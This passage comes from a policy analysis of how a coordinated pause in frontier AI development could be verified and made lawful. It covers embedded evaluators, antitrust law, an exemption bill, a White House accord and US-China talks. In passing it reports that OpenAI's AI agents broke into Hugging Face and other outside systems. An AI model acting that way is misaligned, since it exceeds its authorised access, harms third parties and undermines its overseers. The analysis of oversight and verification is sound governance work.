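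Even a reliable report would cover only one company, so a team at Anthropic could not rule out forbidden work by a contractor or in a government laboratory. Six people also could not read everything. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, could not query the main model, and had to use AI agents that were often unreliable for much of the analysis.

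A rival would also have to take the verdict largely on trust. On 4 December, White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted METR report or the missing information (White, 2026). White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. A less friendly government could expect no better treatment, and could also object that Anthropic had chosen the evaluators. Nuclear inspectors avoid part of this problem because they work for an international agency, although the country under inspection can refuse individual inspectors.

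Rival companies could more easily rely on a shared evaluator. METR works with OpenAI too, so it could in principle tell each company that the other had stopped without revealing any secrets. But OpenAI has agreed to something narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November and concludes that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in one large training run. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, and it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned a hidden run, Apollo might be unable to report it, but it could still report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, which would give rivals a reason to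 ask questions.

A mechanism would also need to specify whom evaluators alert. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter, with serious concerns going first to a senior safety employee, then to the board and, if that fails, to a government. This may be too slow for a pause. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by 68% in a quarter. Evaluators would need permission to immediately tell the agreement's adjudicator about a suspected violation.

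### Secrecy and security

Inspectors who can recognise forbidden research will learn methods that competitors want. A leak would hurt the company and could speed up everyone else during a pause. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators use company laptops, face limits on taking notes off the premises, and wait before joining a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strong enough rules, evaluators might leak less than employees, who can often move straight to a rival. These rules suit evaluators under the same legal system as the company, but a contract would hardly restrain an inspector who reported to a foreign intelligence service. Automated checks that reveal only violations seem more promising in that case.

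Working on site is safer in one way, because remote evaluators need passwords and connections that hackers can exploit. But evaluators may need to see how a company confines its AI agents, and that information would help anyone planning an attack. Companies can log what evaluators do and limit their access to the systems they need. If the limits are too tight, though, evaluators cannot follow up on anything unexpected.

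Companies also run the risk that evaluators' records will have to be handed over in a lawsuit. A US court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. While the scheme is voluntary, only companies that admit evaluators run this risk. Charnock and colleagues think this could discourage participation, which is a fair argument for making evaluators compulsory.

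### Privacy and researchers' freedom

Scher's more intrusive measures include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure offices without personal phones, and official review of papers before publication. He warns that bad actors could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Well-meaning officials could also do harm by writing the rules badly.

His main reply is to automate the monitoring and show material to a person only when the software suspects a violation. Governments could also confine the strictest rules to organisations likely to do forbidden work. These safeguards would help people outside AI more than those inside it. Computer scientists often publish their code, so secrecy rules like those for nuclear weapons would change their working lives considerably. A short pause on large training runs at a few companies could work without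 most of these measures, but a years-long ban on research probably could not.

Embedded evaluators are less intrusive, but they also change how people behave. Employees may censor themselves or move awkward conversations out of the evaluators' sight. Confidential interviews and whistleblower protection would reduce this. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have whistleblower protection too, including against retaliation by their own organisation.

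### Whether the companies will capture their evaluators

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that rules like those for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

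METR publicly disputed part of Anthropic's August risk report, which is evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. But the dispute did not force Anthropic to stop anything. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator's report would force the company to give up a training run.

Evaluators could rotate, disclose their conflicts of interest, and have colleagues who do not work inside the company review their findings. Rotation is difficult because few people are qualified and newcomers must learn the company's systems from scratch. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that publishing the evidence also helps, because outside scientists can then tell a thorough investigation from a lenient one. Anthropic's redactions make this harder in the areas a rival would most want to check.

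None of these measures stops a company from ending the arrangement. Amodei's proposed law would require every frontier company to admit evaluators, and the SAFE AI Act would send in government staff whom the company neither pays nor chooses. Either would address Gyges' complaint about companies withdrawing, if the government could find enough people who understood what they were inspecting.

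## Making an agreement between rival companies lawful

When inspectors confirm that rival companies have stopped training under a joint agreement, they also produce evidence that the companies agreed not to compete. US antitrust (competition) law may forbid such an agreement even when its aim is safety. Felstead (2026) concludes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against signing, even if somebody solves the verification problem.

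### What US law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Anyone who sues under it must first prove that there was an agreement, so a company that slows down entirely by its own choice does not violate it. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se" and refuse to hear any justification.

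A joint pause resembles an agreement to limit output, because the companies promise each other not to develop or release products for a time. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984) that courts "ordinarily" condemn output limits per se. But in that case, which concerned a college sports association's limits on televised football, the Court applied the rule of reason because it accepted that sports leagues cannot exist unless their members agree on some rules. It still struck the limits down. AI companies would struggle to use the same exception, since they can sell models without agreeing on anything, but the case shows that a court may consider the reasons for an output limit before ruling on it.

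Safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so judges could consider only how an agreement affected competition, not whether competition was good for the public.

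That supports Felstead's reading, though the two situations differ. The risks from frontier AI are catastrophic, and most of the people who bear them never bought anything from the companies. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more charitable to a monitored pause triggered by test results. But protecting bystanders is a benefit unrelated to competition, and the engineers' case prevents judges from weighing such benefits.

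Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Suppose 10 million people subscribe to the companies' services, and a jury decides that a six-month slowdown made each subscription worth $2 a month less. The loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. Claims from business customers could add much more. A company worth almost $1 trillion could afford that, but it would also risk years of litigation, further class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

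A US exemption would not protect a company in the European Union, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition. The article's examples include agreements that limit or control "technical development". It allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit.

### Why a firmer pause carries more legal risk

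Felstead regards a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett as the most developed proposal for a joint pause. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other companies, which stop work on similar models. They all resume once somebody has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

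- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is little risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If the companies sign an agreement with one another, a court may treat it as illegal per se.

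Commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause effective, but they also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A shared evaluator such as METR, which could tell each company that the others had stopped, would resemble the auditor in the second design. Anthropic's conditional commitment is a public offer to slow down if rivals do, so a plaintiff could argue that any rival that publicly accepts it has made an agreement.

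Subscribers made much the same argument in September. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in California on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. The plaintiffs say the companies reached their agreement largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed with him. They also cite the July statement by employees. They object to a private agreement among rivals, but accept that each company may slow down by itself and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

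Under the Supreme Court's decision in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), a complaint must contain facts beyond similar behaviour that suggest an agreement. Public replies on the same day are better evidence than similar behaviour, but none of the replies that Huamani describes contains a date, a limit or a promise, so the claim looks fairly weak. Even so, companies now know that customers may sue before any pause begins.

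### Six ways to arrange a six-month delay

If three laboratories want to delay all training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for six months, their legal position depends on how they arrange the delay.

| Route | What the laboratories do | Legal standing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | Each announces its own delay without consulting the others | Lawful | Any of them can restart at any time |
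| Shared safety standard | They agree on security tests to pass before a large run, and each decides when to train | Probably under the rule of reason | A laboratory that passes early need not wait |
| Advance guidance | They describe the delay to the Justice Department, which replies that it does not intend to sue | A federal lawsuit is unlikely | Customers and states can still sue |
| Government-sponsored agreement | They sign at the government's request | Depends on whether a statute protects them | Needs a government that wants a slowdown |
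| Exemption by statute | They notify the Justice Department, then sign | A defence against antitrust claims in the US | They must prove that their purpose was safety |
| Legal duty to stop | They obey a law that forbids such runs | Almost no antitrust risk | Congress must pass the law |

Anthropic's postponement of its next pre-training run in November is an example of the first route. Each laboratory could also publish its evaluators' findings so rivals could see that it had stopped. But none could promise the others that it would stay stopped, and without such a promise each has less reason to wait.

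Competitors commonly write safety standards together. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that courts should ordinarily judge shared standards and safety tests under the rule of reason, and that the law should explicitly protect them where appropriate. However, a "standard" that simply banned large training runs for six months would be effectively the same as the original agreement.

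Companies have been cautious even about standards and testing. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only publicly released models. A pause would most need to cover unreleased models, and an analysis that Lawfare published in March suggested that work on these may face greater antitrust uncertainty. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial.

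Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that Chinese laboratories have been training models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter this. If companies won't discuss protecting their own products, they are unlikely to discuss a pause. Miller, however, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

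### Guidance and government sponsorship

The Justice Department can issue a "business review letter" about a planned agreement, and the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces antitrust law, can issue an advisory opinion. Just Security reports that both often take months, which is too slow for urgent cases. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and have since asked for comments on new ones. Felstead would like the new guidelines to explain when courts should weigh a pause rather than condemn it automatically.

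Guidance is the most popular option among specialists. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat a joint slowdown for safety. Most rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One expert, citing the engineers' case, warned against inviting agencies to weigh other benefits against harm to competition.

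What happened in cybersecurity suggests that guidance may not be enough. In April 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. According to Just Security, so much uncertainty remained that Congress had to pass a law 20 months later. An agreement to hold back a product is also far harder to defend than sharing a warning about hackers.

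In September, Amodei asked the US government to mediate safety talks between companies "or at least enable" them with a narrow waiver. An official's encouragement alone would not protect the companies. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to raise petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

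A government-sponsored agreement is legally safer if a statute supports it. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow them have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Using it to slow production would stretch the Act considerably.

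### The bill to exempt joint delays

Congress has a bill that would cover the three laboratories directly. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training, use or release of AI. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The companies' exclusive purpose would have to be reducing one of six kinds of security risk:

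1. Theft of AI, or its dangerous development or use, by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.
2. Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons.
3. Serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
4. A substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system.
5. AI improving itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the first four.
6. Unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of these or benefits one of the four countries.

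The companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the proposed limit, but they would not need its approval. The department would have to keep the notice confidential, so the public might not learn of a joint pause unless the companies announced it.

If a customer sued, the laboratories would have to prove it more likely than not that they acted in good faith and only for security. The bill allows other motives if they are "insubstantial". If one laboratory's emails showed that its finance director supported the delay because it would postpone $500 million of spending on chips, the customer would argue that saving money was a substantial purpose. The laboratory could lose its protection if the court agreed.

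The bill covers only some of the reasons Favaro and Clark give for a pause. A pause to let researchers learn to control self-improving AI would probably qualify, but one to give labour markets time to adjust would not, because unemployment is not on the bill's list.

The Attorney General could also ask a court to block an agreement made in good faith, by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. Dangerous AI development by China is one of those risks, so an administration that opposed a slowdown could argue that a pause by American companies would only help China catch up. Anthropic makes a similar argument against pausing alone.

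The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), an earlier text that the Republican Bob Latta offered in June, was less favourable to the companies. It protected the exchange of information and assistance for coordinating a delay but did not expressly mention agreements. It would also have let the Justice Department or the FTC remove the protection by deciding that companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition, whereas the July bill would leave those questions to a court.

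Google welcomed the bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Just Security's writers, who helped shape the bill, think its safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill.

Opponents of an antitrust exemption include the administration and critics of big technology companies. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and exemptions at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request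 a ruse. The administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The same article reports that companies had asked for a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

A delay that binds only the three leading companies would give their challengers time to catch up rather than keep them out. But the leaders could save billions on training while still charging customers for older models, and antitrust law exists largely to prevent such agreements. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The requirement to prove that safety is the agreement's only purpose answers this objection fairly well, though the secrecy of the notices weakens that safeguard.

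Felstead prefers a law that requires frontier developers to stop when their models cross a specified capability threshold. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Proposals now before Congress to let the government block dangerous systems could have the same effect if they covered training. The three laboratories would then no longer need an agreement, but they would depend on Congress to set the right threshold.

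### How far rival companies have moved

No known record shows a rival publicly accepting Anthropic's conditional offer in June. In July, however, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao, signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, according to Fortune. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman spoke that week of discussing the "need" to slow AI.

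Amodei's September essay got faster and clearer support. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing development. OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. That delay is better evidence of restraint than Musk's post, but OpenAI acted alone and delayed only one product.

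The companies differed on how much legal help they needed. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before it began giving the public more confidence in its safety. *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asking Congress whether a coordinated slowdown could be illegal. These positions are compatible because a company can admit auditors without the agreement between rivals that a coordinated slowdown would require.

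### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies building frontier models should have:

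1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

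The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, but it leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four commitments requires a company to slow down or pause, whatever its auditors find.

The meetings give rivals a regular place to discuss safety, but Trump's signature does not exempt them from antitrust law. Talks about how to audit a model would carry fairly little legal risk. If the companies used a meeting to agree on a six-month delay, they would face the same legal problem as the three laboratories.

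Supporters can argue that the accord is better than waiting for an international deal. The six companies signed it 17 days after Amodei's essay, whereas the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took six years to negotiate. The accord requires neither Chinese agreement nor new verification technology, and a later pause could use the auditors it puts in place. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

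Others think it amounts to self-policing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Trump himself praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking the accord, and says companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

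Basu also notes a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives could also dismiss warnings from the accord's internal team, so much depends on the board committee. Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the accord changes little for it. The accord would achieve more if it led Meta or xAI to hire auditors they would not otherwise have hired.

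## Bringing in China and other governments

Every company that signed the White House accord is American. In its June essay, Anthropic set a harder condition, which is that laboratories at or near the frontier in several countries must stop under the same terms. A Chinese laboratory is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors unless the Chinese government agrees, and no company can search a foreign state for secret data centres.

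### Who has to take part

Scher and colleagues, whose 2025 draft treaty is the most complete design so far, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, they estimate that the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The six-month estimate may already be too high, since the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public models in December 2026.

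Two governments could therefore start a pause, but they would need others to sustain it. Neither government has published terms for a pause, so the last column of this table is partly guesswork.

| Who | Why a pause needs them | What they would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Most of the leading developers and most AI compute | Proof that China has stopped and cannot overtake in secret |
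| China | The nearest rival developers and a growing chip industry | Access to chips, and a way out of permanent second place |
| Taiwan, the Netherlands and other suppliers | Control over advanced chips and the machines that make them | Security, and a market for what they make |
| Other countries with large data centres | Somewhere for a new rival to train | Continued use of AI, and a say in the rules |

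### What the two governments agreed in September

On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said only that they had discussed issues "relating to AI".

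Xi Jinping, China's president, arrived at the White House four days later and urged that AI stay "under human control" (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The same day, China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at the summit to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit.

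Nobody has explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant an alert. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government can also share only what it already knows. OpenAI took nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were responsible, so Washington could not have told Beijing any sooner. During a pause, the channel could be more useful for asking about a suspicious data centre before making a public accusation.

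President Trump ruled out anything more ambitious as soon as the summit ended. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him saying the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared fears about AI to climate change and other things he calls hoaxes. Asked about cooperating with China, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the same position on 2 October.

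Trump therefore has two objections, and better verification would answer only one. Inspectors could reassure him that China was not using a pause to catch up. But a government that does not believe in the danger sees nothing to gain from a pause, however well it works.

Bessent has gone a little further than the president. On 10 November he said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep people in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met again, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Euronews reported the outcome under the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). It is unclear whether the November round of talks took place.

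China's public position sounds more open to a pause than Trump's, but none of Xi's reported remarks commits China to limiting training or accepting foreign inspectors. While Trump refuses any limit, Xi can call for cooperation without having to say what China would give up.

### How Chinese commentators read Anthropic's call

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (17 June 2026) agrees that a pause would need both the United States and China, but doubts that one is possible. Like American critics, it argues that training is easy to hide and that AI would change faster than diplomats could negotiate. It adds that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups also work on AI, so no agreement could cover everyone, although few of them could afford to train a frontier model.

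Another objection concerns how US military AI work looks from abroad. On 1 May the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on its classified networks. According to Fudan's analysis, this moves leading AI work out of sight. Anthropic's proposal doesn't address military work. A Chinese negotiator would want to know whether a pause covered it, and American evaluators inside the companies might not be allowed to say.

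Fudan's analysis is also skeptical of Anthropic's motives. It treats the company's refusal to permit some military uses as part of its brand, and notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days after the essay. It fairly describes the company's own commitment as vague, but wrongly presents the essay as a call for laboratories to slow down now, as many Western headlines did. The analysis is one university's view and not a government position.

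Before the September summit, Asia Times described a similar suspicion among Chinese state media and commentators. They thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Trump says the United States is far ahead and would lose its lead by slowing down. If Chinese officials agree with these commentators, both governments think a pause would help the other catch up.

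### Whether chip controls help or hinder a deal

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic has long supported these export controls, though its June proposal doesn't mention them. Anthropic is therefore asking for an agreement that needs China's consent while supporting a policy meant to slow China's AI development.

Amodei's September plan leaves coordination with authoritarian governments to its third step. Until then, he argues, democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

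On this view, chip controls lengthen the time the United States can slow down before China catches up. Suppose the United States is L months of progress ahead. If China advances at speed c and the United States slows to speed v, with 1 as full speed, China catches up after L/(c − v) months. With a six-month lead, the United States could move at half speed for 12 months if China advanced at full speed, or for 20 months if chip controls held China to 80% of full speed. With a three-month lead, both figures halve.

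Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never defines the lead. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and working applications. Amodei's rule would then give a different limit for each capability, and the most cautious reading would allow almost no slowdown.

Bauschard also warns that a large American lead could provoke China. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought US companies were close to human-level AI. If so, a policy that lengthens the lead would make a slowdown safer in one respect but also raise the risk of such a response.

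The controls may make China more willing to sign, depending on what happens to them after it signs. In the illustration below, higher numbers are better for China.

| US policy on chips | Value to China of racing | Value to China of joining a pause | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 50 | 45 | Race |
| Controls stay whatever China does | 30 | 25 | Race |
| Controls end once China joins and admits inspectors | 30 | 45 | Join |

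Export controls give China a reason to join a pause because they make racing to develop AI less attractive. But if the controls continue during the pause, they make joining less attractive too, and that reason disappears. They work as leverage only if the United States is willing to lift them.

The leverage also weakens with time. China already makes some notable AI chips. If its factories eventually replaced what it cannot buy, the value of racing under controls would rise back towards 50, and China would no longer want to join once that value passed 45. Inspectors would also find those factories harder to monitor than the Western supply chain.

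The US has not offered such a trade. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the September talks on AI left out chip controls. That probably made it easier to agree on a hotline, but a pause would require far more of China and would need a larger reward. Anthropic could consistently support both chip controls and a pause if it saw the controls as pressure that ends when China accepts inspections. Anthropic took no position on this in its June proposal.

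### The draft treaty of November 2025

The draft treaty makes this trade explicitly. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. They would fund it and be the first members of its Executive Council. The Council could add other powerful states later but could make new decisions only by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would run the system day to day, subject to a veto by either the United States or China.

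If a company wanted to train a medical model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, the training run would be below the treaty's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP but above the level at which monitoring starts.

1. The company's government reports the run in advance, with all the training code and data.
2. American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present, check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
3. Each gives written approval. Either can refuse or ask for changes.
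4. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and can halt the run if it looks dangerous.

The technical body could exempt safe uses such as medicine from parts of this. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, so companies could not simply keep improving them. The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

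The vetoes could make the treaty hard to adapt. In an emergency, the director-general could lower a compute limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. If some research continued despite the ban and algorithms became twice as efficient, the threshold for the training ban would have to fall to 5 × 10²³ FLOP to have the same effect, and either government could block that change. Even so, giving each of them a veto may be necessary to get both to sign.

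Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or chip-making equipment from its members. They could still rent monitored computing in member countries, though the coalition could withdraw that too. Members could trade chips fairly freely because inspectors would watch how everyone used them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, presents a diplomatic problem because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position on nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors.

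If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition would begin with diplomacy, then move to sanctions and visa bans. After that, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or military force.

Anthropic's June proposal resembles this treaty in outline but commits the company to very little of it.

| Question | Anthropic, June 2026 | Draft treaty, November 2025 |
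|---|---|---|
| Who agrees? | Leading laboratories in several countries | Governments, led by the United States and China |
| How long? | Temporarily | Until superintelligence is safe to build, potentially decades |
| What stops? | "Frontier AI development", undefined | Training above fixed limits, and some research |
| Who checks? | Each laboratory must be able to verify the others | Both lead governments and a shared technical body |
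| What about outsiders? | Nobody may use the pause to get ahead in secret | No chips, then sanctions, then disruption |
| Who decides? | Left open | A council in which either lead government can block action |

Both texts call for several countries to stop together, and neither relies on trust. Anthropic does not endorse the use of force, a halt lasting decades, fixed compute limits or a ban on research. Under the draft, the United States would also give up its technological lead, which Amodei is trying to protect.

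### Which step should come first

Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign their treaty. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building between countries, because past arms control developed the same way. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September would be a reasonable start if they get it working.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, is a plan written as a story that begins in the present and supposes governments follow the project's advice. In the story, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner carries out the policy they campaigned on. The United States and China agree to be very open with each other about AI research so that neither has to race. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

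The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, said on a Lawfare podcast in August that he might have put the steps in the wrong order. In the scenario, almost nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks serious American rules should come first, because they are easier to achieve and would make China more likely to agree. He expects people who favour a hard line on China to insist on the opposite order.

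| Plan | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Transparency between governments | Gradually stronger measures | A global ban on large training runs |
| *AI 2040* as written | Minor US rules | A deal between the United States and China | Superintelligence in 2040 |
| *AI 2040* as Kokotajlo would revise it | Serious US rules | The same deal | The same |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Outside evaluators in each company | Common limits among democracies | Coordination with authoritarian governments |

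Kokotajlo's revised order is close to Amodei's. One practical advantage is that a government which has already restricted its own companies has working inspectors and some evidence that its promises are real. But restricting American companies first would use up part of the American lead before China has promised anything, and by Amodei's rule, the domestic stage could last only as long as that lead.

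Waiting for the 2028 election would also take a long time relative to the pace of AI progress. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 90-fold between November 2026 and January 2029. The best models would go from completing tasks that take a person about a week to completing tasks that take almost two years.

### When a state stays out, cheats or leaves

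Neither design would last long without China. The June commitment would not apply, because other developers near the frontier would still be developing AI, and the draft treaty depends on both governments.

A smaller state would be easier to deal with. The coalition could refuse to sell it chips, and the United States and China together could put great pressure on it. But refusing to sell new chips would not affect those the state already has. China would also have to cut off any of its 28 partner countries that refused to join, which could damage it politically.

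The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only a partly encouraging precedent. It has 191 parties, and most experts credit it with limiting the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues modelled their treaty on it, but they think a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a nuclear war, so their treaty would have to work better. Threatening force would not solve this problem with a nuclear power such as Russia, because attacking its data centres could itself start a catastrophic war.

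Cheating by one of the two leaders, the United States or China, raises a different problem. Under the draft, the Council approves short-notice inspections and decides by consensus. If approving an inspection counts as such a decision, either country could block inspections of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both governments keep using their own satellites and spies. It also suggests building chips that the Council could switch off remotely, which would work much faster than sanctions. But the accused government could also veto the shutdown, and it would possess the chips.

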